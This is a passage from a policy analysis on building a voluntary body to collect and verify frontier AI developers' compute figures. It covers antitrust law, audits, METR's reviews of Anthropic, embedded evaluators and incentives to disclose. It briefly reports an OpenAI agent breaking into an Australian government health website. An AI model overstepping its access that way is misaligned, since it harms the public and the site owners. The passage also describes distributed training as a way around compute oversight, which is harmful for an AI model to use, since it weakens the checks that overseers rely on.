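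The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, presents a panel of antitrust experts' views on how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety reasons. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, perhaps as prompt replies to companies that request advice. One warned that industries had often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

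Another panellist warned that a court might refuse to weigh fewer AI accidents against reduced competition, a problem that guidance may not solve. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), where engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a way to prevent cheap, dangerous work. It refused to accept that competition itself was bad for safety. A reporting body would do better to rely on benefits that antitrust law plainly recognises: common test results help customers compare models, and public capacity figures help smaller developers and chip buyers plan.

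Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The effort is linked to Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. According to Lau and colleagues, Congress was still negotiating the bill on December 1, so the exemption had not yet become law.

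### The cyber-threat law and the research law

Supporters of an exemption can cite the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 as a precedent. Under the Act, companies don't violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber-threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. For example, if L-5 broke into a network, Larkfield could send Fenwick the addresses and code L-5 had used, so that Fenwick could block the same attack.

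The Act wouldn't protect a compute survey, because chip capacity is neither a threat indicator nor a defensive measure. The Act also expressly gives no permission to exchange price or cost information, customer lists or future competitive plans. In 2014, before the Act passed, the antitrust agencies stated that properly designed cyber-threat sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Several experts cite that statement as a reason AI developers don't need a waiver. It is a good argument for sharing technical warnings but a much weaker one for sharing capacity data, which reveal more about a company's business than about any particular threat.

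The Act is also close to expiring, as MeriTalk reports that Congress has extended it only through December 11, 2026. The House version of the defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, but a vote to open Senate debate failed by 50 to 46 in July, and the Senate had not started debating the bill by early November. The data series has to run for decades, so a law that lapses every year or so is a poor basis for it.

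The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information about "frontier model risk", which would also let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead favours the draft. It would probably cover a warning that L-5 had passed a dangerous level. It might not cover an industry total collected for forecasters, because the exchange must aim to prevent, investigate or mitigate a risk.

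An older statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, may be more useful for routine reports. It guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to qualifying joint ventures, and those that notify the government can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. The Act's definition of a joint venture includes collecting, exchanging and analysing research or production information. Training compute and test results fit that definition fairly well, but deployment figures fit badly because the Act excludes exchanges about sales, costs and prices that the venture doesn't reasonably need. The Act also excludes agreements that restrict marketing or distribution, and Felstead thinks Congress would have to amend it to cover joint pauses.

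### Before anyone sends a figure

A cautious group of developers would set up the body in this order:

1. Each company hires antitrust counsel, and the body hires its own. Counsel approve the agenda for every joint meeting, attend it and stop any discussion of prices, customers or release plans. Engineers can debate how to count recomputation without telling each other how many chips they expect next year.
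2. The companies appoint an independent aggregator with no commercial stake in any member. It receives the returns, never passes one member's figures to another, and gives members each report at the moment the public gets it. Members do not meet to interpret the results.
3. Counsel write down the scope. The document lists every field, its purpose, its recipients and the minimum delay before publication. It keeps the old safety zone's conditions as defaults and requires counsel to explain any exception, such as a company with 28% of a total. It also says that each member remains free to expand, cut prices and release models whenever it likes.
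4. Before collecting data, the companies ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. They attach the scope document and a sample report with invented numbers. They could ask the FTC for an advisory opinion instead, and the European Commission for informal guidance on any new question of EU law.

The department reviews only conduct that has not yet begun, so the companies have to request a review before the first exchange. A favourable letter would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, and the department could later change its position. The letter would also cover only the plan described in the request. If members wanted to report monthly instead of every six months, or to add planned chip deliveries, counsel would have to consult the department again before the aggregator changed the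 form.

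## Checking whether the figures are true

After lawyers have approved the form, the body still has to check whether the entries are true. A sensible first step is to ask what each company would gain from a wrong entry.

A developer that is raising money or recruiting researchers gains by looking large and ahead of its rivals, so it might count chips that it has ordered but not installed. A developer near a legal threshold has a reason to look smaller. If Fenwick trains a model with 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, leaving out 5% takes it below the threshold in California's and New York's laws. Larkfield has no such incentive with L-4, which is at four times the threshold. The body should therefore check figures just below a threshold most closely, especially if several members report them. Developers also have a reason to understate figures that could alarm the public, especially those on research automation.

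A company can also delay disclosure without writing anything false. If returns cover only models finished by the last day of a quarter, Larkfield can finish L-5 a day later and keep it off the form for three months. Having companies list every run in progress would prevent most of this delay.

In August 2026, Anthropic faced pressure to report both higher and lower figures. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published a risk report saying that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one indicator. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated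 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

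A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was moving more slowly than its estimate suggested, although 1.97 is less than two and none of this proves that the company meant to mislead anyone. The body can avoid this problem by asking for the estimate and its range, rather than whether the estimate is above or below a threshold.

### Which figures are easiest to check

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes computing power as among the most promising things to verify. Frontier models need a lot of it, the chips are physical objects, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The board thinks outsiders could verify the amount of computing, and its split between training and inference, now or in the near future. They can't yet reliably verify a model's inner workings. The table extends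 this reasoning to the body's other figures, in a judgement-based order from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Figure | Evidence from outside the company, or open to inspection | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power at large sites | Suppliers' invoices, electricity bills, satellite images | Chips at small sites |
| Rented chips | The owner's return | Leases with companies outside the scheme |
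| Test results for a released model | Anyone can repeat the test | Whether the model has changed since |
| Training compute | Job logs, compared with chip-hours and electricity | Which jobs contributed to the model |
| Division of compute by use | Customers' bills, for the part that serves them | The company labels its own internal work |
| Test results for an unreleased model | An evaluator with access can repeat them | Whether the company supplied its strongest version |
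| Research automation | Samples of work, interviews with staff | Experts may interpret the same evidence differently |

The body can check figures lower in the table against those near the top, first by comparing a company's chips with its training runs.

### Reconciling chips with training runs

Suppose Ashby has grown to 100,000 H100-equivalents and reports training runs totalling 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, its chips could have performed

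100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That leaves about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP unexplained, twice the amount Ashby reported. The difference could be a secret training run, inference for customers, or experiments that the counting rules put on a separate line. The assumptions could also be wrong. If the chips averaged 13% utilisation, they performed only 10²⁶ operations and there is no gap.

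Chip-hours are better for this comparison, as they are for measuring deployment. Ashby's chips provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the reported training would take about 69 million of them at 40% utilisation. Its records might account for the rest like this:

| Use | Chip-hours (millions) | Records that would support the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reported training runs | 69 | Job logs, dated copies of the model's weights |
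| Serving customers | 75 | Bills, token counts |
| Experiments and internal use | 41 | Job logs, project records |
| Idle, under repair or awaiting installation | 25 | Maintenance and delivery records, electricity meters |
| Unexplained | 6 | None |

The most important records are the job logs, which come from the software that assigns work to chips and show when each job began and ended and how many chips it used. An auditor could pick jobs at random and ask to see the code and output of each one. The auditor could also roughly check the logs against electricity use. By Epoch AI's power figures, 100,000 H100s need about 145 megawatts, or 313 gigawatt-hours over 90 days at full load. If the meters recorded half of that, many of the chips were probably idle.

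Even the small unexplained remainder is enough to train a sizeable model. Six million chip-hours at 40% utilisation could provide almost 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Larkfield has six times as many chips, so the same percentage of unexplained time could be enough for a training run of about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An auditor can use a gap between the figures to decide where to ask questions, but the gap proves nothing until someone has asked them. Figures that match perfectly could still be dishonest, because Ashby could label a training run "experiments" or own chips that it never listed.

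### METR's two reviews of one survey

No instrument measures how much of a company's research AI systems do, so anyone checking claims about research automation has to rely on documents and people. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

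According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave the reviewers the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring of the pace of research, and answered questions in a shared Slack channel. Five employees had first chosen an answer other than "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic went back to all five, and METR received summaries of those exchanges.

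The report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing. METR classed the error as significant in its original review because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Readers of the public report couldn't have found the mistake, since only Anthropic knew what that employee had said.

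METR's other criticisms would apply even if all 16 had answered. Employees who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same option as those who put it at 49%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which might have encouraged reassuring answers. METR judged the evidence inadequate but still agreed with the conclusion, because of its own tests and because, in months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a risky field of science.

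METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review on April 27. In the updated version, METR assumed that Anthropic would mention the missing answer and describe the improvements to the model's tools as "modest", the word used in the survey. METR therefore dropped one significant issue and one minor one, and no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence. It kept its objections to the survey itself, because describing the survey better wouldn't make its 16 answers more informative. METR published both versions and recommended the original. Anthropic didn't use its right to veto publication, and it redacted nothing.

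METR did a much deeper check in the autumn. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and saw data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that the models' scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Much of the uncertainty came from the analysis, so good access to the data didn't remove it.

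The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a contrasting figure from the same assessment. Employees who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A body that had collected only that figure could have badly overstated how much AI was speeding up development.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and lists what METR could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. The public therefore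 has to trust METR's judgement, as it would have to trust a reporting body's. Letting a second reviewer examine the same confidential evidence would make that trust easier to justify.

### Five ways to check

The table's figures for evaluators' staff time come from METR's work at Anthropic and a pilot at OpenAI described below. The hardware estimate comes from the UN board, and the other costs are rough judgements.

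| Method | Cost | Access needed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic auditor | Weeks of skilled work per company | Job logs, invoices and meters | Changes between visits; records the company leaves out |
| Evaluator with standing access | Half a person-year to two person-years per assessment | Internal systems and staff | Subjects that the company puts off limits |
| Supplier records | Low | The customer's consent | How the customer uses the chips |
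| Hardware attestation | Tens of millions of dollars and two years, if it works at all | New devices in chips or data centres | Equipment without the devices |
| Whistleblower protection | Low for the body, possibly high for the employee | A confidential channel | Errors that no employee notices or dares to report |

Auditors are the natural choice for checking compute figures, because they can trace a figure from an invoice to a job log. For less clear-cut questions, a short visit may not be enough. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site and so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers described the agents' output as often wrong or overconfident.

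Evaluators with standing access have more time and can see work before a model is finished. No outside tester had continuous access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for longer than two to three weeks before its release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's September pledge to give outsiders access like an employee's.

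Anthropic has gone further towards keeping that promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of material that may be too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator might therefore confirm Larkfield's chip stock but be unable to publish it, which would be enough for a body that publishes only totals.

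OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

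These four assessments cover model behaviour and safeguards, so checking compute would need a separate agreement. That agreement could use a method from Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), in which a developer makes specific claims and the evaluator tries to verify or falsify them. The method would suit compute returns because they are already lists of specific claims.

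Payment can compromise the independence of any of these outsiders. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR takes no fee, though it accepts free use of the models. A reporting body could choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund, so that no member hires its own evaluator.

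The easiest check is to compare a developer's figures with its suppliers' records. If a chipmaker's invoices show 110,000 H100-equivalents going to Ashby, and Ashby reports 100,000, the other 10,000 may be in a warehouse or with a new owner, and Ashby should be able to say which. The UN board also discusses a system in which cloud companies would verify a developer's notice of a large training run before providing the computing power.

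Hardware attestation means a device produces a signed record that its owner can't alter without detection. The UN board suggests fitting existing data centres with tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors. These would record energy use and the flow of data between chips, but they couldn't show what the chips were calculating, though more ambitious devices could. Experts disagree about whether such methods would work between rival states, with opinions ranging from feasible with two years' work and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Companies that already let auditors into their buildings need such methods less.

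If a developer lies deliberately but keeps its records consistent, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whichever account is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak up. Each member should promise in writing that employees who tell the body's auditor about a false return are not breaching their duty of confidentiality.

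### Compute that nobody declares

All of these checks work best when the body knows where the chips are. Simulations by Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, suggest that a well-funded developer could avoid large, visible data centres by spreading a training run across many small sites with ordinary internet connections. This appears feasible even above some legal compute thresholds, though it wastes a lot of computing power and becomes far more expensive for the largest models. The simulations extrapolate from smaller published experiments and don't show that anyone has attempted such a run.

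A member with large data centres has little reason to go to this trouble, since it could much more easily mislabel a job in its own logs. Undeclared compute is a bigger danger to a binding cap than to a voluntary scheme, because a cap gives companies a reason to hide compute. It also limits what anyone can say about developers outside the scheme. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and using forensic accounting to look for spending that the declared equipment doesn't explain. A voluntary body could ask an auditor to do this forensic accounting on its members. It should still call its published total "declared compute", because it can't count the rest.

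### Labels and corrections

Each published figure should carry one of these labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Matched | Evidence from outside the company agrees with the figure |
| Inspected | An auditor or evaluator saw supporting records that the public can't see |
| Reported | The company supplied the figure and nobody has checked it |
| Estimated | The body calculated the figure because the company sent none |
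| Missing | There is no figure, and the body has not assumed one |

The last label would have prevented the mistake in Anthropic's survey. For a total, the body can publish the amount under each label if the breakdown passes its confidentiality tests. Suppose a total of 3 million H100-equivalents consists of 2.1 million matched, 0.6 million reported but unchecked, and 0.3 million estimated. A reader can then work out that a 20% error in the reported amount would change the total by only 4%.

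Some returns will be wrong however careful the checks are, so members should agree in advance on what happens next:

1. A member tells the body about a mistake within 30 days of finding it. Prompt, honest corrections carry no penalty. Deliberate false submissions need separate treatment, as they do in finance.
2. The body publishes corrections with its next scheduled report, or sooner if one changes a total by more than 2% or shows that a company has crossed an agreed limit.
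3. The old figure stays on the record beside the new one, with the date and the reason, much as METR kept both versions of its review.
4. The body doesn't name the member. If the total rose from 3 million to 3.03 million and readers knew that Ashby had made the correction, they would also know that Ashby had been wrong by 30,000 chips. Small corrections can wait until the body has several to publish together.

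After a few years, the body can also publish the average size of its revisions. If revisions have typically changed its first estimate of quarterly growth by two percentage points, readers will know to give little weight to a one-point rise.

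## Getting developers to join and to keep reporting

A developer can avoid all of these checks and corrections by never joining, or by leaving once its figures become embarrassing. The founders of a voluntary body therefore need to know when companies will disclose facts about themselves without a legal requirement. AI developers have mostly not done so readily, although an old result in economics suggests that companies may need little persuasion.

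### When silence gives a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately that a seller who can prove the quality of its product may reveal it even when the quality is poor, because buyers take silence as a sign of poor quality. Suppose an auditor scores five developers on how well they protect their models from theft, and the scores are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If nobody publishes, customers assume that each developer has the average score of 50, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. The other four then average 40, so the developers with 70 and 50 publish too. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 publishes, and customers can infer that the remaining developer scored 10.

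The chain breaks easily. If publishing harms each developer as much as losing 15 points would, perhaps because attackers learn something from the audit, the developer with 30 does better by staying silent and letting customers assume 20. For the chain to hold, customers also have to know that a score exists, since otherwise a company with a bad score can pass for one that was never audited. The company must be unable to lie, which is one reason the checks on members' figures matter. Customers also have to notice the silence and hold it against the company. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this last condition in a laboratory experiment, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Players with bad results often withheld them, and the players on the other side weren't suspicious enough of the silence.

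The theory also requires the audience to agree on what counts as good news. Everyone prefers a developer with better security, but people may disagree about compute. An investor may see Larkfield's 600,000 H100-equivalents as a strength, while a legislator who fears a race may find the same number alarming. If Larkfield says nothing, it could be hiding a high figure from the legislator or a low one from the investor. Disclosing compute also helps rivals, so the theory gives little reason to expect developers to do it.

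### A ranking that lost half its participants

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a rough test of whether developers will report voluntarily. It scores them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of their training data to their policies on misuse. In 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 23 companies to submit reports on their flagship models, and seven did. A year earlier, 14 of 19 had agreed. Of those that declined, one said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to enterprises, and a third said it was too busy.

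The team also scored six companies that had sent nothing, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, using what they had published. The average across all 13 was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. That drop exaggerates the change, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the group of companies was different. The fall in participation is better evidence that developers were becoming less willing to disclose, although stricter questions may have put some of them off.

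Nine of the indicators concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, who provided it, the energy and water used, the carbon emitted, and how the company divides compute among its teams.

| Compute indicators met, out of nine | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | IBM, Writer |
| 4 | DeepSeek |
| 2 | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 1 | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
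| 0 | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The four companies with one point earned it by saying that they used their own computing clusters. OpenAI submitted a report but disclosed none of the nine items, so a company can take part without sharing its figures. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, and still came third overall. If the public took silence as bad news, these companies should have suffered for it in some way, but there is no sign that they did.

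The companies that did disclose had customers who wanted the information. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs all sell mainly to businesses, which take on some of a model's risk when they build products with it. Wan and colleagues think this gives such developers more reason to be open than companies that serve consumers have. The five Frontier Model Forum members they scored all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The founder of a reporting scheme could draw on customer demand by asking banks, hospitals and government purchasers to prefer suppliers that report.

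Showing companies their draft scores also helped. They responded by clarifying, correcting or adding to their disclosures on an average of 19 indicators, which raised their totals by almost ten points. A reporting body should show every company its draft entry before publication, including companies that have refused to join. But if the body publishes outside estimates for non-members, developers that want to impress investors will correct estimates that are too low and keep quiet about those that are too high, so their corrections will push the total upwards.

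### Promises that nobody monitored

A public promise to report doesn't guarantee that a developer will keep reporting. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on subjects such as safety testing, security and information sharing, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on whether there was public evidence that it had met them by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%.

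The four indicators on information sharing are the most relevant here:

| Indicator | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| The forum shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

All 16 companies met the first indicator by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last one, and both had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly. Companies evidently found it much easier to join a consortium than to share information through it. By contrast, all 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps them sell the models.

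A company that scored zero on a commitment in this study may still have kept it, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and the company could have briefed officials in private. The scorers also disagreed on about a quarter of their initial ratings, partly because promises such as "advancing privacy" were so vague. The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so neither the public nor the other signatories could tell who had kept them.

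Wang and colleagues recommend that companies make promises suited to their place in the industry, each stating a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. They also suggest that signatories publish a report on their actions after six months. Members of a reporting body should therefore promise to send specific data fields, under a named version of the counting rules, within a set number of days after each quarter, rather than promise to "share relevant information on compute".

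In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire to track how developers of advanced AI apply a code of conduct that the G7 countries had agreed for them. About 20 organisations answered the same questions in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT. The questions cover how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, report on them, govern themselves, label AI-made content, and invest in safety research and projects of public benefit. Organisations answer mostly by describing their practices in writing, so they can take part without revealing much, and their answers can't be added up. The scheme is useful evidence that large rivals will fill in a common form, but it doesn't ask them to report their compute.

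### When rivals do share

Frontier developers have shared sensitive information when they expected to benefit. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement, announced in 2025, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In 2026 members used the Forum to counter outsiders who were copying their models by distillation. If Larkfield spots a network of fake accounts collecting L-4's answers for this purpose and describes it to Fenwick, Fenwick can look for the same pattern among its own customers. Fenwick may later warn Larkfield in the same way. Both companies lose something if the copying continues, and neither has to reveal how many chips it owns to share these warnings.

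OpenAI behaved differently when its own system caused the harm. One of its agents got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was slow to tell the government. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate. One of the 18 recommendations from a multi-agency review was to consider legal deadlines for reporting AI misbehaviour and cyber incidents involving agents.

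A victim has every reason to report what happened. A company at fault faces embarrassment and perhaps legal consequences if it reports, while others get most of the benefit. Routine compute figures fall in between, since they rarely incriminate the sender but reporting them doesn't protect it from anything. Incidents and tests that went badly are closer to the Medicare case, and a founder shouldn't assume that companies willing to report chip-hours will also report those.

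### Possible hosts

A new body might find it easier to recruit members if it grew out of an arrangement that developers had already joined. Four candidates stood out in early December 2026:

| Possible host | Participants | Main purpose | Collects or pools compute data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Safety research and warnings | No |
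| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Not among its reported functions |
| White House accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls and audits | No |
| Paris call | Six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere | Disclosure of capabilities and risks, independent testing, early warnings | Not among its reported commitments |

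The Frontier Model Forum already exists and has experience of exchanges between rivals. Its *Our mission* describes a non-profit funded by fees from member firms and overseen by a board of their representatives. That arrangement suits an association that writes guidance for its members, but it would be a poor one for a body that has to tell a member its figures are wrong.

The planned Authority has a broader job. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar organisation in July 2026 to test the most powerful systems before release. He expected industry to provide most of the money because the work needs expensive specialists and computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began holding working-group meetings that month. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構*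 (2026), OpenAI's Altman said the leading labs would have to set up a standards body even without the government's support.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), which summarises reporting by The Information, gives the most detailed account of the plan. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't settled the membership rules or decided whether it should run tests itself. Running tests could duplicate the work of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to face assessment at first, although they might later if their models became capable enough. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR.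 If METR also checked members' reports, she would have to stay out of decisions about METR's work.

Stan adds that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create organisations to respond to outside concern without solving the underlying problem. Others feared that open-source developers would have no say in the rules. No launch had been reported by December 4, 2026, and the reported plans don't mention compute data. Three founding members would also be too few to publish regular totals without exposing each other's figures.

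The White House accord of September 2026 has more suitable signatories for this purpose. They include all five developers whose chip stocks Epoch AI estimates, along with Nvidia, whose sales records could help confirm many of the developers' returns if customers agreed. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they could raise the idea of a common return at those meetings. They were to hire their auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

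None of those duties extends to compute, and the accord has no penalties or supervising agency. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that the FTC might still act against a company that breaks a public promise. If so, a precise promise would be easier to enforce than a vague one, so a cautious company lawyer would have a reason to prefer vague wording.

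The Paris call of November 2026 commits its signatories to more disclosure than the accord does. They agreed to disclose their frontier models' capabilities, limits and risks, and to follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments hadn't signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. The call's duties suit a reporting scheme better than the accord's do, but its membership is weaker because it lacks Google and Meta, two of the largest owners of AI chips.

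A sensible founder would recruit from the accord's signatories, set up the body separately with its own staff, and use the Authority's accredited auditors if the Authority ever opens. Waiting for the Authority to do the work itself would mean waiting for companies to agree on a mandate they haven't yet discussed in public.

### Why a good report may have no volunteers

Members should get the pooled report when everyone else does, to avoid trouble under competition law, but this means a developer can read it without joining.

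Suppose each company that joins makes the shared report worth $1 million a year more to all five large developers, members or not. Joining costs a company $2 million in staff time and lost secrecy. If all five join, each gets $5 million of value for $2 million, a gain of $3 million. But if one of them, Larkfield, stays out while the other four report, it gains $4 million because it pays nothing. Its four rivals can make the same calculation, so the reporting body never opens, even though all five would have been better off with it.

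Founders have two ways to change the calculation. One is to make the agreement take effect only when all five companies have signed. Larkfield then chooses between $3 million and nothing, because there will be no report without it. This also means no company has to reveal its figures first. The drawback is that any of the five can block the agreement, for example because it dislikes a definition.

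The other way is to offer something that only members receive. It can't be an early look at rivals' chip counts, but other benefits are less of a problem:

- An outside check of the member's own figures, with a label that it can show to customers and investors.
- A single return that several governments agree to accept, in place of separate forms for each.
- A part in writing the definitions, within limits.
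- Warnings about attacks and dangerous behaviour from other members.

Reciprocity, which Kolt and colleagues proposed for safety reports, makes sense for the last item, and the Forum's exchanges show why companies might accept it. But a member that withheld an urgent warning to punish another for not reporting could put the public at risk, so the rule should cover routine bulletins but not emergencies.

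If these benefits are worth $1.5 million a year, Larkfield gets $4.5 million by joining the other four and $4 million by staying out. It will probably join, but it would lose only $500,000 a year by leaving.

### Money, votes and the way out

That margin limits how harshly the body can punish members. If it fined Larkfield $2 million for a late return, Larkfield would save money by resigning. Sanctions have to be small at first and work mostly through reputation. The body could send a private reminder, then publicly mark the return as missing, then suspend the member's label and other benefits. It should reserve expulsion for deliberate falsehoods, because expelling a company for lateness would leave more data missing from the industry total than the late return did.

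Basing membership fees on reported chips would give companies a financial reason to report fewer, even though charging in proportion to chips seems fair. Broad fee bands based on audited revenue would be safer. The body should also avoid depending on any one member for funding. If Larkfield paid 40% of a $10 million budget, its resignation would cost the body $4 million, which could make staff reluctant to query its return. Founders could cap each member's share of the budget at 25%, collect fees two years ahead and seek grants for the rest.

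Members' votes should be most restricted on questions where they have the most to gain. Leaving most reinforcement learning out of the count would cut L-4's reported training compute by a fifth, so a vote on definitions can change how large a company looks. Members should propose rules because they know the technical details, but a board with a majority of independent directors should decide whether to adopt them. A new definition should apply from the following year, so that no company can use it to improve a bad quarter's figures. Members should have no vote on whether to publish a result.

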